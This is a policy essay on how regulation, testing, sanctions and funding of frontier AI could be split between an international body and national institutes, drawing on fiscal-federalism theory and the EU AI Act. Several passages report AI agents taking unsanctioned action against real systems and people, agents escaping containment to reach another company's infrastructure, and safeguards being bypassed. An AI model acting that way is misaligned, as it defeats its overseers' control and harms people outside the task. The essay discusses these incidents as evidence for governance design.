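# Dividing regulation and funding of frontier AI between an international body and national institutes

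## What national and international AI bodies exist, and what can they do?

Frontier AI means the small group of general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, so its membership changes as new models come out. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other firms build products on top of them. Legislators often define a fixed threshold by the amount of computation used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares three such thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵, a tenth of that, while South Korea uses 10²⁶ together with two further tests. A model between the two figures therefore faces extra duties in Europe, unless its provider can rebut the presumption,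 but falls outside the Korean class.

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI models, but the risks reach every country where people use them. This is the main reason several governments now want an international body, meaning an organisation of states with some authority over frontier AI. No such body exists as of December 2026. There are national institutes, a network through which they cooperate, an EU office with legal powers over developers, and a UN panel and forum for information and discussion. A new body would have to share four jobs with national authorities: setting standards, testing models, punishing breaches and raising money.

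A national institute is a state body that evaluates advanced AI models, usually called an AI safety institute or AI security institute. The host state is the state where a frontier developer or its computing facilities are located. Competence, in the legal sense, is a level of government's power to act in a given field. An institute with excellent engineers can still lack the competence to order a company to do anything.

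An assessed contribution is a membership payment that a state owes to an international organisation under a fixed formula. A voluntary contribution is a payment that a donor chooses to make and can stop, and it is sometimes restricted to a stated purpose. A fiscal transfer is public money raised in one jurisdiction and spent for the benefit of another, for example if Norwegian taxpayers paid for model testing in Kenya.

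### The national institutes

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best documented of the institutes. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. Its work includes capability tests, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a user could already achieve. This work has produced evidence that a government could hardly get otherwise. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the institute published an account of nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

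The institute's testing has no statutory basis. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot compel them to change a model because of its findings. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a British minister telling the House of Lords that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". This access lasts as long as developers see a benefit in it. In a Commons exchange that Westminster Brief also carries, the MP Anneliese Dodds said the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped the Grok model from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. A minister replied that the law already made a number of those cases illegal and that talks on further policy were under way.

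The institute's place within government is also unsettled. In July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham decided to disband DSIT and move its work to a larger department for business, innovation, science and trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, expected any such reorganisation to take twelve months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. He asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum.

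The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its budget is easier to trace than the British institute's. For fiscal year 2026, congressional negotiators directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to new work through CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST's AI work the following year, treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million. NIST's own slides, *Budget updates and discussion*, list CAISI at $11.0 million and show a request to raise that to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027.

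The $28.0 million is a request, and Congress would have to appropriate it. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the executive wants to protect CAISI while cutting the agency that houses it. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor and so a weak source on legislation, reports that a discussion draft of a federal bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI until 2029. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

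The table sets these two beside three other bodies. "Unconfirmed" marks a staff or budget figure without an official source.

| Body | Legal footing | Access to models | Staff and official budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statutory mandate, no enforcement powers | Developers submit models by agreement | Over 100 technical staff; budget unconfirmed |
| US CAISI | Centre within NIST, on discretionary funding | Voluntary process at federal level | $11.0 million, with $28.0 million requested for 2027; staff unconfirmed |
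| Canada's Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute | No enforcement powers | Developers take part by agreement | Unconfirmed; the 2026 national strategy promises expansion |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | No enforcement powers | Develops evaluation tools; no binding duty on developers to submit models | Unconfirmed |
| European AI Office | EU AI Act, with supervision powers and fines | Can demand access under the Act | Unconfirmed |

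Singapore's institute works mostly on methods. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* describes it as helping to develop evaluation tools and common best practices. Unlike the other bodies in the table, the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has legal authority over the developers of the riskiest models under the AI Act. It still buys some of its expertise from outside, including from METR, a non-profit evaluator with a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

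A state that hosts AI developers can have power over them even if its national institute is weak. In June 2026 a US government directive required the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic had no way to verify nationality in real time and switched both models off for all users for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. No national institute outside the United States could have ordered the suspension.

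### What the mapping of twenty jurisdictions found

The best evidence so far on whether the British pattern is typical comes from an August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues, which covers nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union. They call all twenty "AI middle-powers", meaning jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some weight as markets, rule-makers or participants in international talks. The sample therefore excludes the United States and China. It includes the United Kingdom and France. France qualifies because Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral AI's models fall below the frontier threshold.

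Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's statutes, decrees, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills. They coded each relevant provision under four subjects: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and serious incident reporting. In 205 cases a completed search found nothing, and they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The final dataset contains 382 provisions from 101 legal and policy instruments, and 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law.

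Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on AI evaluation, but only six are binding. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU's, but the detailed findings include South Korea's. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment.

Schwab and colleagues name ten institutes without enforcement powers, those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They count the European AI Office as the eleventh evaluation body and the only one that can act on what it finds. In their discussion, however, they write that no safety or evaluation institute in the dataset has enforcement powers. Both statements can be true only if the second treats the AI Office as a regulator. That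 is the more sensible reading, since they also list the Office among just four AI-specific bodies with enforcement powers. Two of the others are in the United Arab Emirates, and the fourth is a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill.

Of the 144 public bodies in the dataset, 48 percent have enforcement powers. Most of the 144 are ministries and sectoral regulators, such as financial supervisors and data protection authorities, which existed before they had any AI duties. The bodies that can test frontier models are separate from those that can punish companies. Schwab and colleagues regard this separation as a matter of mandate, which a legislature could change.

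The dataset records what legal texts provide, and practice can be stricter. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a country with no binding AI law may still exert a good deal of pressure, much of it through public procurement. The dataset also excludes defence and national security, so it could miss something about the British institute, which ministers have presented as part of protecting national security since the statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Because its categories are based partly on the AI Act, the dataset was always likely to favour the EU.

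### The network of institutes and the UN bodies

The institutes have cooperated since 2024 through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which leaders agreed to create at that year's AI Seoul Summit. The founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), does not commit anyone to testing a particular model or sharing results. In its press release from the summit, the UK government said the network would build "complementarity and interoperability" between the institutes' technical work. Members were to share information about models and their risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, and pool resources for research.

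A network of national institutes can agree on common ways to measure AI capabilities without a treaty. This is useful because institutes that measure the same capability differently cannot rely on each other's results. But the network cannot give its members powers they lack in their own countries, and an institute that has access to a model only by agreement with the developer may not be free to share what it learns.

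The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and publish a yearly report that may inform but not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss the panel's findings and exchange experience. Neither body can adopt binding rules, inspect a developer or impose a penalty.

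The panel can still state its view of events. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Biometric Update reports that the panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control of such systems.

### The September 2026 Call for Control

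Incidents like these put the idea of an international institution on the agenda of heads of government. On 21 September 2026, as the UN's annual high-level week opened, Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is published on the Finnish president's website. It contains three requests.

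The first is addressed to companies, which should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The second is addressed to governments and regional organisations, which should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. In the third, the leaders ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". This institution should be able to set standards, enable verification (checking whether a state or developer does what it has promised) and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

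Twenty-two leaders signed the statement at launch. They represent the European Commission and twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (whose president and prime minister both signed), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement is still open for endorsement, but there is little sign that the number has grown. A Biometric Update article with figures from 23 November still gives it as twenty-two.

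The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China. Two days before the launch, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and American and Chinese officials were discussing their own channel for AI concerns. Of the ten countries whose institutes appear in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, only four signed: Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. Most signatories therefore have neither a frontier developer to regulate nor an institute to test its models.

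The Call does not mention enforcement or funding. It addresses its request for "mandatory" testing to companies, which cannot impose requirements on their competitors. It also calls for every region to have access to trusted evaluation, but does not specify who would pay for it. The Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the Call is not binding, establishes no UN agency and leaves the technical thresholds open. Some vagueness was probably necessary for Kazakhstan, Kenya and the Commission to agree on a text.

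UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, which also noted that the leaders had not asked for a slowdown in AI development. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, was less pleased. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He said the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion. These powers do exist, and using them needs no new institution, but they would not help a country like Kenya, which has no comparable leverage over a foreign developer.

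### What followed, up to December 2026

Within a week of the Call, Singapore went further. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards to the General Assembly. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. He wanted to begin with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and incident reports, because countries do not trust one another enough for more. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action supporting the proposal.

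France, which had not signed the September statement, produced its own text, the Paris Call. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants by video, and some of them signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and its signatories. Six states signed: France and five that had also signed the September statement, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, whereas no companies had signed in September.

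The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and creating a public repository for them. They mention the network of institutes as a way to make results comparable across countries. The passage on authority transfers no powers to the international level. In it, developers promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities.

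Several governments took part in the meeting but did not sign the declaration. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, attended, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. American developers have therefore signed a declaration that the US government has not. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported no official EU representative among the participants, which is odd given that the EU has the only evaluation body with enforcement powers. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could oversee models differently, and Burnham said he would put AI high on the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked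 teeth, in the words of Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reported. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build political support ahead of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update notes that even if states agreed on a convention along Singapore's lines, they would still have to decide whether jurisdictions would recognise each other's evaluations and whether an international body or national governments would enforce the rules.

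## How can one decide which level should hold a power?

Economists have studied this question for decades, mostly for taxes and public services within one country. Their theories show that the answer depends mainly on how much a country's policy affects other countries and how much countries differ in what they want, though they do not settle who should govern frontier AI.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

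The usual starting point is a theorem by the American economist Wallace Oates. It applies to a public service whose benefits stay inside the district that provides it, and which the central government could not provide more cheaply. If residents of different districts want different amounts of the service, letting each district choose its own amount is at least as good as imposing any single amount on all of them. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* quotes the theorem's 1972 wording, which says that "it will always be more efficient for local governments" to provide the right amount.

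The theorem applies only under certain conditions, and at least two of them don't hold for frontier AI. The first is that there are no spillovers, meaning one country's policy causes no costs or benefits in another. If Britain makes a developer fix a dangerous model, users in Kenya are safer too. A British government has little reason to count that benefit, so it will tend to do less than would be best for both countries. The second is that there are no economies of scale, so doing a job once for everybody costs as much as doing it separately in each place. If twenty governments each tried to build a team like UK AISI's, they would pay for many of the same tests twenty times and compete for the same few specialists.

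The theorem also assumes that the centre imposes the same level everywhere, although a well-informed centre could in principle give each district what it wants. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons why a centre is unlikely to do so. A central agency does not know what people in each place want, and even if it did, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give some areas more than others. Climate treaties have set different duties for richer and poorer states, so an international body tends towards uniformity but does not always impose it.

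Oates advised placing each service at "the lowest level of government that encompasses spatially the benefits and costs". He called this a guideline and noted that it is harder to apply to the European Union than to a nation state. An international body with no taxes or voters of its own is even further from the setting he had in mind.

Countries' laws don't clearly show how much countries differ in what they want. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost all governments address the same four subjects in similar terms and draw on the same few international texts as models. They differ in the legal force of the provisions, in which functions they build, and in whether they impose duties through a general AI law or through the rules for one sector, such as finance. Some of these differences may reflect what citizens want, which is Oates's reason for leaving a power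 with the states. Others probably reflect legal habit, in which case citizens would lose little under a common rule.

### Fiscal equivalence and subsidiarity

*The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (Olson, 1969) examines whether the people who benefit from a public good are also the people who decide on it and pay for it. When a good also benefits people who aren't taxed for it, those who pay provide too little. When the taxes fall on more people than the good benefits, a small group can vote itself benefits at everyone else's expense. Model testing in Britain is an example of the first case, because British taxpayers currently pay for tests that also help people in countries without an institute. Decisions can also affect people outside the country that makes them. When the US directive led Anthropic to switch off two models, users in every other country lost access, although their governments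 had no part in the decision.

Applied strictly, Olson's principle would require a separate authority for each public good, with a membership that matches the good's beneficiaries. Running that many bodies would be expensive and would lose economies of scale. The principle is more useful as a check on proposals. A planned body is likely to be underfunded if most of its beneficiaries would pay nothing towards it, and to cause resentment if most of its payers would have no vote.

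Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. Its classic statement is in Pope Pius XI's encyclical *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), which calls it an injustice for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. The Treaty on European Union made the principle a legal test, which requires both that member states cannot achieve the aim well enough and that the Union can do better because of the action's scale or effects.

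Under Oates's approach, one compares two totals and chooses the level with the larger. Subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on the higher level, so a slight gain would not justify centralising. The principle's weakness is that it has no fixed standard for whether the lower level performs well enough, so governments that disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is will also disagree about whether national measures are sufficient.

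### Weakest links and best efforts

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. AI experts who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good, in a statement that Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes. The main consequence, according to *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), is that states and companies are tempted to free-ride, or let others pay, because whoever pays for safety gets only part of the benefit. The label does not fit everything in the field. A government can keep its test results secret, so they become a public good only when it publishes them.

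The strength of this temptation depends on how individual efforts combine. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* distinguishes five types of global public good, and AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his classification. The table below gives one of his examples for each type. The last column, which is not from Barrett, applies the types to frontier AI. Model weights, a term used in the table, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

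| Type | The outcome depends on | Barrett's example | Counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most successful attempt | Asteroid defence | Finding a method that keeps advanced models under control |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Disease eradication | Protecting the weights of a dangerous model from theft |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Climate change mitigation | Collecting reports of incidents |
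| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Not deploying models above an agreed level of danger |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | Common formats for tests |

AI Impacts classed the technical problems of AI safety as a single-best-effort problem, and the danger of one country seizing the benefits of superintelligence for itself as a mutual-restraint problem. The post was about a future in which governments have replaced companies as the leaders of AI development. In Barrett's scheme, enforcement is usually a problem for all types of goods except best-effort and coordination goods.

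The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link goods with an island that dikes protect from the sea. Each citizen builds the dike on his own land, and the whole island floods if the lowest one breaks. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) explains that the best reply in such a game is to match the lowest effort among the others. There is little free-riding because nobody gains by doing less than everyone else. But a group can get stuck with low dikes if each member expects the others to build badly, since nobody gains by building higher alone. The members mainly need assurance that the others will do their part, which verification can provide. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding is least common with weakest-link goods and most common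 with best-effort goods.

Frontier AI risk looks most like a weakest-link problem. If one host state lets a developer release a model that helps people build weapons, strict rules elsewhere do little to contain it. But only states that host frontier developers or hold copies of their models can be the weakest link. Moldova signed the September Call, but the strictness of its own rules has almost no effect on whether such a model gets built. Host states also earn money and influence from their developers, so unlike players in a pure weakest-link game, they can gain by being laxer than the rest. This makes their situation closer to mutual restraint. Other countries can still reduce the harm from a dangerous model, even after its release, by improving their defences against cyberattacks.

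Safety research is different, because one successful method could help everyone who applies it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may form a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough at stake to pay for a public good even if nobody else contributes. They add that great powers may still speed up a race between them if they act without coordination.

### A two-country example

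A small model shows how spillovers and national differences trade off. Two countries each choose how strict to be with frontier developers. Country i chooses the strictness s_i, and its gain is

a_i·s_i − ½s_i² + e·s_j

where s_j is the strictness of the other country. The number a_i measures how much country i values its own strictness. The cost, ½s_i², grows faster as the rules get stricter. The spillover e is what the country gains from each unit of strictness next door. Let a be 4 in the lenient country and 6 in the strict one. All these numbers are invented.

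An extra unit of strictness benefits a country by a_i and costs it s_i, so a country that looks only at its own gain stops at s_i = a_i. The two countries therefore choose 4 and 6. The same unit also benefits the neighbour by e, so the joint gain is greatest where s_i = a_i + e. For any other pair of choices, the joint loss is half the squared gap between each country's choice and its optimal level, summed over the two countries.

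With a large spillover, e = 2, the optimal levels of strictness are 6 and 8. If the countries choose separately, each falls short by 2, and the total loss is ½(2² + 2²) = 4. The best uniform rule is 7, which is 1 too strict for one country and 1 too lenient for the other, so the total loss is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. With a small spillover, e = 0.5, the optimal levels are 4.5 and 6.5. Separate choices lose only 0.25, while the best uniform rule, 5.5, still loses 1.

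| Joint loss compared with the optimum | e = 2 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | 4 | 0.25 |
| Best uniform rule | 1 | 1 |
| Best minimum standard | 1 | 0.125 |

The loss from uniformity is the same in both columns because it depends only on the gap between 4 and 6. A uniform rule is better than separate choices once e is greater than 1, which is half that gap. Oates's theory describes the same trade-off, in which larger spillovers strengthen the case for central control and larger differences between states weaken it.

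A minimum standard is a common requirement that states may exceed but not fall below. With e = 0.5, a minimum of 4.5 raises the lenient country to its optimum. The strict country stays at 6, which is 0.5 below its optimum, so the loss is 0.125. With e = 2, the best minimum is 7, which binds both countries and is therefore the same as the uniform rule.

The minimum of 4.5 works well only if the strict country stays at 6. If its government treated the minimum as a target and relaxed its own rules to 4.5, the loss would be 2, eight times as much as with no agreement. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a different model in which a weak safety floor can also leave safety lower than no floor would. Other floors in the model make both players better off because each can rely on what the other will do. The players are companies along one development chain, so the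 result is only a warning about what might happen between states.

A rule that raises the joint gain can also leave one country worse off. With e = 2, moving from separate choices to the uniform rule raises the joint gain from 46 to 49. The strict country's gain rises from 26 to 31.5, but the lenient country's falls from 20 to 17.5, so it would refuse to sign. A payment of more than 2.5 and less than 5.5 from the strict country would leave both better off. Even the mild minimum of 4.5 lowers the lenient country's gain by 0.125 when e = 0.5. Where states join only by consent, an agreement that is good overall may therefore need a fiscal transfer.

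The model is highly simplified. It assumes that both governments know their own interests and keep their promises, and that a central rule costs nothing to run and contains no mistakes. It also assumes that the spillover is the same in both directions and adds up steadily, as with an aggregate-effort good. If the risk were weakest-link, the laxer country's choice would be decisive. Finally, the model assumes that developers cannot move, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, among the problems that are harder to solve without international coordination.

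If developers can move, governments may compete for them by relaxing their rules, which critics call a race to the bottom. The evidence for such races is weaker than the phrase suggests. Oates reviewed studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the American states, and none found that spending on pollution control or environmental quality had fallen. He also reported simulations by Ian Parry in which competition between regional governments for capital usually cost only about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. But the American record offers only limited comfort about AI, because people who live near a polluting factory vote in the state that regulates it, while most people whom a badly controlled AI model could harm do not vote in the state where its developer is based.

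### The case against a central body, and the replies

Oates's theory assumes that the centre treats every district the same. Besley and Coate (1999), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, dropped that assumption and still found a case for decentralisation, based on political behaviour. In their model, two districts pay into a common budget and send representatives to a legislature, which can give each district a different amount. If the representatives do not cooperate, those in power spend mainly on their own district. With no spillovers, the other district gets nothing. If the representatives cooperate, voters exploit the common budget by electing representatives who like public spending more than they do, and the legislature spends too much.

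In Oates's analysis, centralisation is better for two identical districts as soon as there is any spillover. Besley and Coate found that, even for identical districts, the spillover must exceed a certain level before centralisation is better. Their simulations suggest that this level is higher when the districts differ more. Large spillovers favour centralisation because each district then wants good provision in the other too. For frontier AI, this makes the objection to centralisation weaker for controls on dangerous models, which protect everyone, than for spending on local institutes, which each government would want at home.

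Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked instead at the history of international organisations, and one of their main worries was speed. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. If twelve months are three generations of frontier models, as Tarassenko reckoned, those eleven years would span more than thirty generations. Talks tend to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than the rest, which is clearly true of AI.

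A central body can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Cihon and colleagues call such institutions brittle, because the features that keep them stable also make them slow to adapt, and one public failure could discredit later and better attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists less regulatory experimentation as a drawback of coordination. This objection is strong, but national regulators can share mistakes too. Most of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped draw on the same few international texts, so a mistake in those texts would spread even without a central authority.

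Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should control, is also a risk in both centralized and scattered systems. Lobbying one body costs less than lobbying many, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they also note that powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum in a scattered system, while poorer states and civil society groups cannot.

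The hardest problem the paper raises for an AI body is choosing between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without Senate approval. The United States and China did not sign even the non-binding September Call, so a strict treaty would probably begin without the two states that matter most. One answer is to split the subject into several agreements, so that a great power can join some and refuse others.

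Dividing governance among many bodies also has drawbacks. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons for decades although they are powerful greenhouse gases, and climate negotiators had no authority to stop this. By contrast, the World Trade Organization has been influential enough that environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) predicts several overlapping institutions for AI, with none in charge of the others. Klein and Patrick think this suits a subject with many separate problems and lets states make progress without a treaty, but they concede that it leaves gaps and duplicates work.

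This overlapping system also lets states take a matter to whichever forum suits them. China is promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which gives them one more choice. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) presents it as an emerging part of the system.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that how a body is designed matters more than whether it is centralised, and that a badly designed central body would be worse than none. They suggest periodic renegotiation and clauses that end a rule unless members renew it. Their paper covers AI as a whole and predates all the national institutes. A body with a narrow task, such as frontier models alone, would avoid some of their objections, but not the one about membership.

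### Applying the tests to five functions

An international level can set units of measurement and test formats with little enforcement, because states gain from making the same choice and have little reason to want different ones. Duties on developers are harder to set internationally because governments disagree about how much risk to accept. If spillovers are moderate, a minimum standard provides most of the benefit while imposing little uniformity. The larger the spillovers, the higher the minimum has to be, until it binds even the strict states. Either way, the text should make clear that the minimum is not a target.

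Model testing offers large savings from scale, since one good test can inform every government that sees the result. Testing can also be separate from the decision about what to do next, so governments could share an evaluator and still choose different levels of strictness. This would avoid the drawbacks of a uniform rule. But the host state has the most power over access to the model, and a single evaluator's error would mislead everyone. It would therefore be worth paying a second institute to repeat the most important tests.

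Incident response depends on speed. When OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, any company with similar systems would have wanted an early warning. Warnings are easy to send and benefit many others besides the sender, so states have good reason to agree on a common reporting channel in advance. An order to shut a system down has to come from an authority with legal power over the operator, usually the host state, because an international vote during an emergency would take too long.

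For sanctions, the tests conflict. A host state that punishes its own developer bears much of the harm, while other countries get much of the benefit, so it will tend to punish too little. On Oates's reasoning, this favours a higher level. However, an international body would have no courts or police in the host state, and a wrong or captured decision would do the most damage here. Subsidiarity points to a compromise in which national authorities punish companies and the international level acts only if a government fails to do so.

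Research is the closest to a best-effort good, so free-riding should be worst here, which is a reason to fund it jointly. The joint funding need not go to a single laboratory, and several independent teams are more likely to produce a success. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a joint safety project useful if it can work efficiently and get access to the models it needs to study. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable. The countries that pay for such research may have good reasons to withhold some of the results from others.

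## How do federations and the European Union divide regulatory powers?

Federations and the European Union have long divided regulation between a central authority and member governments, but their arrangements differ in who writes the rules, who supervises companies, who can overrule whom and who pays. This section covers the EU's arrangements for AI, banks and personal data, and the American law on air pollution. The EU is the closest existing thing to an international regulator because its members are still sovereign states, although it binds them far more tightly than any worldwide organisation does.

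| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who supervises | Who can overrule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU legislature; the Commission adjusts the threshold | The Commission's AI Office | EU Court of Justice | EU budget |
| EU AI Act, most other AI systems | EU legislature | National authorities | Courts | National budgets |
| Euro-area banking | EU legislature | European Central Bank for large banks, national authorities for the rest | The central bank can take over any bank's supervision | Fees from banks, for the central bank's share |
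| EU data protection | EU legislature | The authority where the company has its main base | A board of all national authorities, by vote | National budgets |
| US Clean Air Act | Congress and a federal agency | Mostly the states, under approved plans | The federal agency, with its own plan | States, federal grants and polluters' fees |

### AI in the European Union

Under the principle of conferral, the EU can act only where its member states have given it the power to do so by treaty. No treaty article mentions AI, so the legislature based the AI Act mainly on its power to harmonise national laws for the single market. In 2000 the Court of Justice ruled that a directive against tobacco advertising exceeded this power and annulled it, partly because banning advertisements on posters and ashtrays did little for trade between member states. Member states remain responsible for national security,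 and the AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Within its powers, the EU can bind a government that voted against a law, because most laws need only the European Parliament's consent and the support of 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the EU's population.

The Act puts general-purpose models under central supervision and leaves most other AI to national authorities. *Article 88*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the duties of model providers and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The official reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of centralised expertise, which is Oates's argument from economies of scale. A national authority cannot act against a model provider itself, but it may ask the Commission to do so, according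 to the second paragraph of the article on ai-act-law.eu.

The European Commission explains that it can also designate further models with an equivalent impact and change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It changes the threshold by a delegated act, which lets it update the number as the technology changes without a new law. Either the Parliament or the Council, where the national governments sit, can block the change within three months, or six if it extends the period.

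The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For practices that the Act bans, the maximum fine is 7 percent or €35 million. Since 2 December, the banned practices have included placing on the market AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and national authorities and the AI Office enforce this ban together (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

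Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts the office's powers over models among the strongest that any government has claimed over frontier AI. But Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect. UK AISI's technical staff is about three times as large.

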